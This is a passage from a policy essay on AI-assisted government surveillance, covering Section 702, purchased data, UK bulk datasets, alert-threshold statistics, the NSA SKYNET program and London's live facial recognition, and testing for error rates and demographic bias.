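Congress missed its April 2026 deadline for renewing Section 702, passed short extensions, and then let the law lapse on 12 June. Collection didn't stop, because the law allows it to continue for as long as the court's existing approval lasts, and companies must still hand over data. The approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

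In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress takes over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long wanted agencies to obtain a warrant before searching for Americans. A warrant rule tied to search terms would do little to restrict a model that finds Americans by meaning, so Congress would need to cover the model's answers as well.

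Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, governs a larger programme of overseas collection that doesn't depend on renewal. It lets agencies gather data in bulk without naming a target. In one case, the NSA stored the content of nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas for 30 days at a time. No court supervises this collection, and the FBI has no specific rules for searching it for information about Americans. An agency that found the Section 702 rules inconvenient would therefore have an incentive to task its models on this data instead, wherever the two sources overlap.

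### Data that agencies buy

US agencies also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. The Court extended that reasoning to location histories covering even a short time in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when they compel a company to produce records, not when they pay a broker for them.

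The known purchases are very large. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys data for its operations, FedScoop reported. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* reports that insurance claims, medical bills and airline passengers' flight details are also for sale.

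In Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, compares the government's warrantless purchase of location data to police paying your landlord for a spare key and walking in. Nobody would call that search constitutional without a warrant. The analogy is imperfect because landlords don't sell keys to all comers, whereas brokers sell location data to advertisers and could sell it to foreign governments. One can fairly ask why the FBI should be the only customer that needs a judge's permission. The best answer is that the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. A report to the director of national intelligence, quoted in The Conversation's *US agencies buy vast quantities of personal information on the open market*, conceded that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices.

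Buying data has legitimate uses, and Bang and Gallagher note in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that it can yield valuable intelligence. But AI makes the same data more revealing. Older software connected datasets by finding a name or phone number that appeared in both. Language models can recognise people from what they write and how they write it, and researchers have used them to match anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. A tasking that permits "anonymised" data should therefore also forbid the tracker from identifying the people in it.

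A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection when purchased data is "sensitive", for example because it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information. Each agency decides what counts as substantial and which safeguards to apply. The policy doesn't name location data as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter* that the government generally needs a warrant to get historical cellphone location records.

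In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first report on intelligence agencies' data purchases, with figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some of what they spend. Federal law enforcement has published nothing comparable, and *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should require it to. Some legislators also want to restrict what agencies can buy. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, passed the House in 2024 but never reached a vote in the Senate. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is still pending.

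Without disclosure, Congress can't judge what agencies would lose under a ban, though disclosure itself wouldn't prevent any purchase. Congress would learn more from a list of the kinds of data each agency buys, roughly how many Americans each kind covers, and which taskings use it than from total spending. Just Security recommends that Congress go beyond purchases and require agencies to show that their limits on retention, masking and queries still work when a language model searches the data.

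### The United Kingdom's bulk datasets

A single law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, governs most of what the United Kingdom's intelligence agencies intercept, obtain in bulk or hold. It covers *bulk personal datasets*, such as travel databases, which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies and are unlikely to become so. To keep and examine one, an agency generally needs a warrant from a minister, which a senior judge serving as a judicial commissioner must approve.

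The warrant must list the operational purposes for which staff may select material from the dataset. Each selection must be necessary for one of those purposes and proportionate to it. This is closer to a tasking than anything in Section 702, because the warrant ties the purposes to the dataset and the prime minister must review the overall list every year. The purposes can be fairly general, though, so a warrant doesn't replace a specific question like the coast guard's.

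In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of an agency can authorise such datasets, and once a judicial commissioner has approved a category of data, further datasets in that category need no separate judicial approval. The change makes it easier to hold large collections of published material, which developers need to train AI models.

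Privacy International concluded in November 2026 that the Act "leaves serious gaps" on AI, and that the intelligence agencies can get exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, especially automated decisions. The structure of the Act supports at least part of this complaint, because the Act regulates which datasets an agency holds and why its staff select records from them, but has no separate stage for training a model on a dataset or for the inferences a model produces by combining several.

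For example, an agency might hold public social media posts under the lighter rules and travel records under a warrant. A model given both could infer who is religious and where they worship, which neither dataset records. A judicial commissioner could ask about this when considering whether a warrant is proportionate, but the Act doesn't require the agency to say which models it will run on the data.

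### Whether a machine's search is an intrusion

The agencies have a serious argument that machine filtering protects privacy. If software discards irrelevant messages, no analyst has to read them. The US surveillance court accepted this argument in 2023 when it considered an NSA system that builds smaller datasets out of a large one. It found that automated processing intrudes less than human review and may increase privacy. The smaller datasets were less likely to contain Americans' information, and analysts still had to make a proper query to open them. Defenders of Section 702 add that a query collects nothing new, a point Lawfare makes in its account of how queries work.

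Many legal scholars agree that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by itself. Orin Kerr, a law professor, says the intrusion occurs when a person observes the information, although he excludes AI searches from his analysis because their workings are so opaque. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a broader test, under which the law should intervene when information leaves the automated system in a form that others can observe. An entry on a no-fly list would meet this test even if nobody had read the messages that led to it.

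Critics reply that the search itself is the intrusion. The federal appeals court in New York took a version of this view in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), holding that each search for an American in the Section 702 database must be reasonable on its own and suggesting that some might need a warrant. It compared the database to a phone that police have lawfully seized but may not search without a further warrant. The surveillance court disagrees and considers the programme's safeguards as a whole. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court, arguing that messages collected from foreign targets reveal much less of an American's life than a phone does. That is probably true of most Americans in the database, but not of one who writes to a target every day.

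The privacy benefit of filtering also depends on what analysts do with the time it saves. Suppose an agency searches ten million private messages to answer one question. A keyword search returns 20,000 for analysts to read, while a model goes through all ten million and passes on 500, so analysts read 40 times fewer. But if they use the saved time to work on other questions, they will read as many messages as before, and the agency will have investigated 40 questions instead of one.

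A tasking should restrict the questions a tracker may be used to answer, as well as the number of people who may read the results. A model that looks for messages about a named foreign arms dealer searches everyone's messages but produces results about the dealer's contacts. A model that looks for people with particular political opinions has to classify each person in the database, and the people it names may face consequences even if an analyst reads only one line about them. The agencies' argument is fairly convincing for the arms dealer search but weak for the political one.

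### How a tasking widens

Suppose the coast guard's tracker works well. In January the fisheries department asks for its alerts, because ships that go silent may be fishing illegally. In February an officer adds phone location data from a broker to find out who was aboard one ship. In March the director extends the tasking for a year because everybody now uses the tracker. Each step is reasonable, but the coast guard now has a system that follows crews for purposes no official considered together.

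FBI staff searched Section 702 data for people arrested during protests and ran checks on political donors, and the surveillance court called the bureau's violations "persistent and widespread". During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents against civil rights and anti-war groups at home and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, as Just Security recounts. With a language model and purchased data, a much smaller staff could build as many files.

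An agency may have good reasons to widen a task to look for something new. In 2025 the government asked to use Section 702 against drug trafficking. The court refused in February and approved a new certification in April, according to ODNI (2026). The agencies had to state the new purpose and get a judge's approval before they collected anything for it, though this didn't guarantee a narrow result. The coast guard could have a similar rule requiring a new tasking and signature for any new question, dataset or recipient of alerts.

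Technical barriers also help. ODNI reports that the FBI's searches for Americans rose slightly in 2025 but stayed below the level of earlier years, and credits this largely to technical and policy controls. The Brennan Center disputes claims of better compliance because nobody audited the searches that staff made through the filter tool. Both may be right, since controls on the main search box can work while staff search through another tool. An agency therefore needs to log searches at the database, whichever tool sends them. For stronger protection, the coast guard can keep phone data out of the tracker entirely.

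Expiry dates force an agency to make its case again. Goitein (2026), in testimony for the Brennan Center, notes that Section 702 is one of the few US surveillance powers with an expiry date, and calls its expiry a rare chance to reverse a drift towards warrantless surveillance. But an expiry date can do little when other approvals outlast it, and the programme has kept running since June. For the coast guard's tasking to end on 31 March, its computer system has to cut off the tracker's access to the data that day unless the head of maritime operations has signed a new tasking.

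## Setting the alert threshold when threats are rare

The coast guard's tasking contains a yes-or-no condition, whether a ship lost more than a third of its speed. Most trackers produce a score instead, so the agency has to choose an alert threshold. The choice is hardest for an agency looking for people who plan violence. Nearly everyone it screens is harmless, so most of its alerts can be wrong even if the tracker is very accurate.

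### From error rates to precision

Suppose border officials screen 10 million travellers in a year, and 100 of them are threats. The *base rate*, the share of people screened who are threats, is one in 100,000. The officials' tracker has a *miss rate* of 10 per cent, so it issues no alert for 10 of the 100 threats and correct alerts for the other 90. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless travellers who trigger an alert, is only 0.1 per cent, but there are nearly 10 million harmless travellers, so the tracker issues about 10,000 false alerts. Its *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore 90 out of about 10,090, or 0.9 per cent.

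Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of rates. Call the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false positive rate f. The chance that a randomly chosen traveller is a threat and triggers an alert is b(1 − m). The chance that the traveller is harmless and triggers one anyway is (1 − b)f. Precision is the share of all alerts that come from threats:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

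In this example f is 100 times b, so false alerts far outnumber correct ones. A tracker that missed nobody would raise precision to only 1 per cent, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 8 per cent.

The rule is easier to apply using odds. An alert multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by (1 − m)/f, which here is 900. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at about 1 to 100,000, so they rise only to about 1 to 111. Like Hank Asher's list of 1,200 people, the alerts would be far better than chance, but 99 per cent of them would be wrong.

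### Narrowing the search and checking twice

The officials could screen fewer people. Suppose they screen only the 10,000 travellers who share an address, phone number or booking with a known suspect, and 50 of these are threats. The same tracker would catch 45 threats and flag about 10 harmless people, so precision would rise to 82 per cent. But the officials would never screen the other 50 threats, so they would catch half as many threats as before.

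The 82 per cent figure also holds only if the tracker makes errors at the same rate in the smaller group. The software may wrongly flag a suspect's relatives more often than ordinary travellers, because relatives travel with the suspect and phone the same people. If the false positive rate in this group were 1 per cent, precision would be only 31 per cent.

Alternatively, the officials could screen everyone and run a second program on the people flagged. Suppose the second program misses 10 per cent of threats and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If the two programs err independently, 81 threats and about 100 false alerts will remain, for a precision of 45 per cent. The officials would lose nine threats and remove 9,900 false alerts, a far better trade-off than narrowing the search.

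But the programs often won't err independently, because whatever caused the tracker's error may also cause one in the second program. If both compare faces, both will probably misidentify a man who closely resembles a suspect. If both read the same passenger record, a clerk's typing error will affect both. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 false alerts come from resemblances or errors that the second program never catches. The second program will pass those 2,000 alerts, along with 80 of the other 8,000, and precision will be below 4 per cent.

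The second program might do this badly even if its 1 per cent rate came from an honest test, because testers normally measure that rate on ordinary travellers. The officials need to know how often it is wrong about harmless people whom the tracker has already flagged. They will do better with *corroboration*, meaning evidence from a source that doesn't share the tracker's data or its errors. A fingerprint can clear a lookalike, but a second face matching program often can't. (Shared misses are less of a problem. A second program that misses only the 10 threats the tracker already missed will not lose any of the other 90.)

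### Moving the threshold

The table shows the effect of different thresholds in the traveller example, with a single check. It assumes that the scores of threats and of harmless travellers follow bell curves with the same spread, far enough apart to produce the original rates.

| False positive rate | Threats caught, of 100 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
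| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 74 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| 0.0001% | 35 | 10 | 78% |

The officials can choose any row, but they would need better data or a better tracker to reduce both kinds of error at once. Real scores rarely follow such simple curves, especially at the extremes, so an agency has to measure its own tracker's error rates before it chooses a threshold.

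### The cost rule

The right row depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_f be the cost of acting against a harmless person, and C_m the cost of leaving a real threat alone. If someone has a probability p of being a threat, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_m. Acting is better when p × C_m is larger than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

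p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose officials judge that missing a threat is 10,000 times as bad as questioning a harmless traveller. They should then question anyone whose probability of being a threat is above about one in 10,000. Detaining a harmless person for a week does much more damage, so suppose that missing a threat is only 100 times as bad as detaining one. Detention then requires a probability above about 1 per cent. The average alert in the original example, at 0.9 per cent, would justify questioning but not detention. An agency that takes several kinds of action on a tracker's alerts therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

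The rule applies to each person's own probability, which can be far below the average for all alerts. In the bell-curve example, a traveller who scores exactly at the 0.1 per cent threshold has about a one in 1,900 chance of being a threat, compared with one in 112 for the average alert. If an agency sets its threshold by average precision, it will act against many people whose own scores don't justify it.

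The rule can also require far more questioning than officials expect. If officials rate a miss as 10,000 times as bad as needlessly questioning someone, they should lower the threshold until they question about 33,000 harmless travellers a year and catch 95 threats. That is roughly 90 needless interviews a day, and the formula does not account for these interviews competing for the same staff. It also assumes that questioning a threat prevents the attack. If questioning prevented only half of attacks, the probability needed to justify it would roughly double.

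### Who decides what an error costs

Nobody can measure C_m for a terrorist attack precisely, so an agency can defend almost any threshold by assuming that a miss would be bad enough. Officials have a reason to assume this, because they take the blame for a missed attack while travellers bear most of the burden of false alerts. If the agency accepts the supplier's default threshold, nobody at the agency has decided how heavily to weigh a miss against a false alert.

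An outsider can estimate the ratio that a threshold implies. Moving from a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would spare 9,000 harmless travellers and miss 16 more threats. Officials who refuse that change are treating a missed threat as at least 560 times as bad as a false alert. They may be right, but the official who approves the tasking should write the ratio down, and somebody who answers to the public should review it. Otherwise, the agency that most fears missing a threat will also decide how much everyone else must put up with to avoid it.

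### SKYNET

The NSA faced this problem when it searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides that NSA analysts prepared in June 2012, describes the search. The analysts scored about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. (Press accounts often describe these as 55 million people, but one person can have several phones.) The data included 80 features of how each phone travelled and communicated.

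The analysts started with only seven known courier phones. Their first program compared every other phone with the average of those seven, and to catch half the couriers it had to flag at least 20 per cent of harmless phones, or about 11 million. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It still missed half the couriers, but it cut the false positive rate to 0.18 per cent. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that this would mean about 99,000 false positives among 55 million phones. When the analysts added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 phones.

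Precision depends on how many courier phones there were, which the slides don't give. If there were 100, the best version would have found 50 of them among some 4,450 alerts, a precision of about 1 per cent. If there were 1,000, precision would have been about 10 per cent.

The error rates are uncertain because they rest on few cases. The analysts had only seven couriers to test on, so a true miss rate of 30 or 70 per cent could easily have produced a measured rate near 50. They estimated the false positive rate on 100,000 random phones, so the 0.008 per cent comes from about eight phones. Chance alone could put the number of false positives among all 55 million phones anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. Another measure, based on how high the known couriers ranked, got slightly worse when the analysts added the extra training data.

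ZME Science quotes Patrick Ball, a data scientist who works on human rights, as saying that the NSA's assessment of its program was "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had tested it on the same records it trained on. The analysts avoided this mistake for the seven couriers by holding out each phone in turn, training the program on the others and checking whether it could find the missing one. But this only shows that the program could find a courier who resembled the other six. Couriers the NSA didn't know about may have behaved differently.

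The analysts also checked the 500 highest-scoring phones and found that the NSA was already targeting 21 of them for surveillance, compared with an average of 0.64 in a random 500. They took this as a sign they were "on the right track". The program was clearly finding phones that interested the NSA, but the phones' owners were not necessarily couriers. If NSA staff had originally targeted some of the 21 because of suspicious travel, the check couldn't corroborate the program's results, because both were based on the same reasoning.

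The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide gives his employer, but also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and lists a number for him in a US terrorism database. A reporter who covers militants has good reasons to go where their couriers go. An analyst who checked the alert against that database would have found apparent confirmation, even though the travel and contacts behind the alert could also have put him in the database.

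Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* made the most serious charge against the programme. The published slides describe scores and surveillance targets but don't show that a score led to a strike. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a second set of slides, includes a stage of "analytic triage" after the automated analysis, which suggests that staff reviewed the results. A precision of 1 per cent might have been tolerable if the scores only helped analysts choose which phones to examine next, but it would have been indefensible as the basis for a strike. The public doesn't know how heavily the NSA relied on the scores, or whether it still uses the programme.

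### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and its results look like the opposite of SKYNET's. The force's latest deployment record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), covers 6 January to 16 October. Most watchlists had between 17,000 and 18,700 entries, and the similarity threshold was 0.64 throughout. A few of the record's entries are incomplete, but they total about 4.65 million faces, 2,900 alerts, 1,500 arrests and 17 confirmed false alerts.

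That is a precision of 99.4 per cent. The Met lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed, and even if all of them were wrong, precision would still be almost 98 per cent. According to South West Londoner, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

The high precision has two causes. The false positive rate is tiny, at roughly one face in 270,000. The base rate is also much higher than in the traveller example, because the Met mostly puts its cameras in crime hotspots and uses a long watchlist. At least one face in about 1,600 belonged to somebody on the list. A trial by British Transport Police at London railway stations shows how much this matters:

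| Deployment | Faces scanned | Confirmed false alerts | Arrests from matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon town centre, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Railway stations, from February 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition*. The railway figures come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026), which puts the cost of the railway trial at about £320,000. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that nobody outside the Met can verify the Croydon claim, because the force hasn't released its full evaluation. The deployment record shows one confirmed false alert between January and March at North End, Croydon's main shopping street, which fits the claim but doesn't cover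 the pilot's first three months.

If the figures are right, the two systems had nearly the same false positive rate, but almost every alert was correct in Croydon and none was correct at the stations. The railway watchlist covered serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, so fewer people on it may have walked past. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) also reports that British Transport Police said they had set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people, which may have made the software miss people it should have caught. It isn't possible to tell from the published results whether no wanted people walked past or the software failed to recognise them.

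The Met's record has the same gap because it doesn't include misses. If the cameras missed 10 per cent of the listed people who walked past, about 300 went unnoticed, and if they missed half, nearly 2,900 did. Precision would be 99.4 per cent in both cases, so it can't show whether 0.64 is the right threshold.

A small trial can also make a system look more accurate than the trial proves. The UK Home Office aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent when it tested live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. The system scanned about 7,500 faces at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for*. The target rate would have meant seven or eight false alerts, so the system probably beat it. But a system with a true rate of 0.04 per cent could also have produced none in the trial,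 and it would produce about 4,000 false alerts among 10 million travellers.

### What London's figures leave out

The Met counts an alert as true if the software identified the right person, whether or not police had grounds to arrest them. By that measure, the system is 99 per cent precise. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objects that most of the people flagged in an earlier annual report were not wanted for arrest. If only alerts that led to an arrest counted as true, precision in 2026 would have been about 52 per cent, though some of the other alerts probably concerned people under court-imposed conditions, whom officers may have good reason to check.

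False alerts also don't fall evenly on everyone. Eight of the ten in the Met's 2025 annual report involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were black and everyone ran the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about one time in 18. If 40 per cent were black, the chance falls to about one in 80. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because the software is more likely to confuse people who look alike. The Met cites independent tests in which the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at its usual thresholds. Ten cases can't overturn that finding, but they are a good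 reason to keep counting false alerts by ethnicity.

The length of the watchlist also affects the number of false alerts. The software compares each face with about 18,000 entries, so the 17 false alerts amount to one for every five billion comparisons. At the same threshold, a list ten times as long would produce roughly ten times as many false alerts. A force that lengthens its list should therefore reconsider its threshold.

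For now the Met makes these choices itself. A court has found its policy lawful, which lets it choose its threshold but doesn't establish that it has weighed the harms correctly. Big Brother Watch complains that Parliament has never passed a law governing live facial recognition. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, wants the government and Parliament to avoid over-regulating the technology.

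### The defence that an alert only prompts a closer look

Police and intelligence agencies often answer complaints about false alerts by saying that an alert doesn't settle anything. Rowley makes this argument in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, where he stresses that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Under the cost rule, C_f is small because a closer look takes little time, so a fairly low probability is enough to justify one. The argument is good when the look really is brief. In Croydon, officers stopped the person whom the software had wrongly flagged, quickly saw the mistake and let them go.

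But a closer look can impose a much greater burden. South West Londoner reports that after a false alert, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents as evidence that he was the wrong man. An agency that relies on this defence should measure how long its closer looks last, record what they involve, and use the results to set C_f.

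Minor checks can also add up. If each traveller whom the tracker wrongly flags loses half an hour, 10,000 false alerts will take 5,000 hours of innocent people's time. The defence that each check is minor also doesn't address the complaint that the police scan everybody's face. The Met scanned 4.65 million faces to get 2,900 alerts, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts but not the number of faces scanned.

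The defence is weakest when the closer look is secret. Thompson knew that officers had stopped him and could complain about it. If an analyst responds to a high score by reading someone's messages, that person will probably never find out, and so can't point out the mistake. The agency will receive few complaints and may conclude that its false alerts do almost no harm.

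## Testing the system before and after it is fielded

The officials in the traveller example could compare thresholds only because they knew their tracker's miss rate and false positive rate. A real agency has to measure both. US agencies call this work *test, evaluation, verification and validation*, or TEVV. The supplier's figures are a start, but error rates depend on the cameras, the records and the people screened, so a tracker that did well in one place may do badly in another.

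Trackers are harder to test than most software because agencies have so little ground truth. If officials question a flagged traveller and find nothing, he may be harmless or he may have hidden his plans well. Secrecy makes testing harder still because few outsiders can see the data and point out mistakes. Conditions also change between the test and the field, and some of the people a tracker looks for will change their behaviour to avoid it.

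### Misses that nobody sees

Suppose officials investigate all of the roughly 10,090 travellers the tracker flags in a year. They will learn roughly how many alerts were correct, but nothing about the 10 threats the tracker missed, because nobody investigates travellers without an alert. If a fault made the tracker miss 50 threats the next year, officials would see 50 correct alerts instead of 90 and might well conclude that fewer threats had travelled.

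If the supplier retrains the software on these results and counts everyone without an alert as harmless, the software will learn to treat people who resemble the threats it missed as safe.

The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample of the unflagged cases, which works when the agency is looking for something fairly common. Suppose a language model sorts 100,000 intelligence reports and picks out 1,500 as relevant to a question, of which 1,200 really are. An analyst reads a random 1,000 of the other 98,500 and finds five relevant ones. That suggests the model missed about 490 reports, or 29 per cent of the relevant ones. Because this estimate is based on only five reports, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 49 per cent, but even the low end of that range is enough to show the agency that it has a problem.

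Only 10 of the nearly 10 million unflagged travellers are threats. A random check of 10,000 of these travellers would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a threat. For a 95 per cent chance, officials would have to investigate about 2.6 million people, each thoroughly enough to recognise a threat. Concentrating on people who scored just below the threshold would probably find more missed threats per check, but it would reveal little about threats with very low scores.

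### Planting cases with known answers

When real threats are too rare to find by sampling, an agency can stage test events and check whether the system detects them. The Border Patrol could send staff across the scrubland at recorded times and count how many walks produce an alert. A coast guard could have one of its own ships slow down near an undersea cable. Officials who screen passenger records could add fictitious ones, with a hidden mark so that nobody acts on them. The people who review alerts shouldn't know when a test is running, or they will pay more attention than usual.

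British police have done this with face recognition. In 2022, 401 volunteers made 3,988 walks past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff, mixed in with the public. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, later ran the saved video through a newer product from the company Corsight, with the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist of about 180,000. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software recognised the volunteers 89 per cent of the time at a threshold of 55. (Suppliers use different scales, so this can't be compared with the Met's 0.64.)

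Several test conditions probably made the software look more accurate than it would be in real use. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were good and taken the same day, whereas a wanted person's may be years old. The organisers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones, and every day was sunny. Even under these conditions, the hit rate on Oxford Street was 84 per cent on one day and 91 per cent a week later.

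The software performed much worse in a second field test. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during an Essex Police deployment, and the software identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) discusses the two studies as tests of the same algorithm. Differences in cameras, settings, software versions or photographs could explain the gap. A force that relied on the first test would expect to miss about one in nine people on its watchlist, but it might miss one in two at its own site.

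### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the Border Patrol sends out 300 test walkers and the tower detects them all. The true miss rate is probably not zero. If it is m, the chance of detecting all 300 is (1 − m)^300, which is about 5 per cent when m is 1 per cent and smaller when m is higher, so the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n cases without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

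The same rule applies to false alerts, and it gives the 0.04 per cent limit for the Holyhead trial.

Once a test produces errors, the uncertainty in the measured error rate depends mostly on how many there are. With k errors, the 95 per cent margin is about 1.96/√k of the measured rate, so an agency needs about 384 errors to measure a rate to within a tenth of its value. If a tracker has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or one error per 1,000 harmless cases, the test needs about 384,000 harmless cases.

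| What the agency wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the miss rate is below 1% | 300 planted cases, with no misses |
| A miss rate of around 10%, to within 3 percentage points | About 384 planted cases |
| Whether the false positive rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 harmless cases, with no false alerts |
| A false positive rate of 0.1%, to within a tenth of its value | About 384,000 harmless cases |

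The agency can easily get harmless test cases from ordinary recorded traffic. At a base rate of one threat per 100,000 travellers, a sample of 384,000 would contain about four threats, too few to distort the result. Planted threats are harder to arrange, so agencies will be tempted to reuse the same few people to play them.

Repeated walks by the same volunteers weaken the test, because the formulas assume that each case is independent. If the software struggles with one volunteer's face, it will probably struggle on all ten of that volunteer's walks. The National Physical Laboratory allowed for this by first calculating a hit rate for each person, and its overall hit rate of 89 per cent had a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the 3,988 walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. The walks therefore supplied about as much information as 1,200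 independent ones.

### Testing for different error rates between groups

A system's average error rate can be acceptable even when its error rate for one group of people is high. To test for this, the US standards institute, NIST, sets a single threshold for each face recognition algorithm and measures the errors in each group separately. Using a single threshold matters because an agency normally does the same in the field. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the threshold is set so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. NIST then compares the false match rates of 50 groups, formed by dividing people by region (five), age group (five) and sex (two).

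Missed matches and false matches have different causes. Poor photographs cause many of the misses, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points too low for tall people. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, because some faces look alike and the software may have been trained on too few people from a group to tell them apart. An agency can reduce misses with better lighting, but it may need a different algorithm or a higher threshold to reduce false matches.

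A 2019 NIST study found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. But a few accurate algorithms that search a whole database had no detectable difference in false positives, according to a summary of the study that Explore AI Ethics (2019) republished. NIST's figures for comparing two photographs don't always apply to database searches, which need their own test.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight software shows how much a conclusion about fairness can depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 40, with the full watchlist of 180,000, the software wrongly matched black women on 10.2 per cent of their walks and white women on 0.2 per cent. At 55 it produced only seven false alerts, involving three people, all black or Asian. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at 55 and judged the software equitable at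 that setting.

Seven errors are too few to support that judgment firmly, and the laboratory acknowledges that it cannot use them to detect a difference between groups. The measured false alert rate for black volunteers was 0.54 per cent, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true rate could be close to zero or more than twice the measured rate. A finding of no statistically significant difference often means only that the test was small. A better argument for the software is that a watchlist of 18,000 should produce a tenth as many false alerts, which would probably keep every group below the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests. That argument fails at a threshold of 50, where the laboratory expected about one false alert for every 375 black women who walked past and judged the software inequitable.

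Essex Police says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is reasonable at a threshold of 55 but wrong at the lower thresholds, so a force that lowers its threshold to catch more people can't rely on it.

In Essex, the problem was uneven hit rates. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge researchers found the cameras significantly more likely to identify black people than people of other ethnicities. Most of these identifications were correct, but a wanted black man was still more likely to be caught than a wanted white man. The force paused its deployments in March 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026), which had warned the force a year earlier about failing to check the software's accuracy, complained that the cameras had by then scanned 2.5 million people. A test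 with 200 volunteers is small enough that the force could have run one before deploying the cameras.

The laboratory's test of the face search on the UK's Police National Database found even larger differences. DIGIT reports that the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, though these figures came from a "limited set of circumstances". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

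### Audits of gunshot detectors

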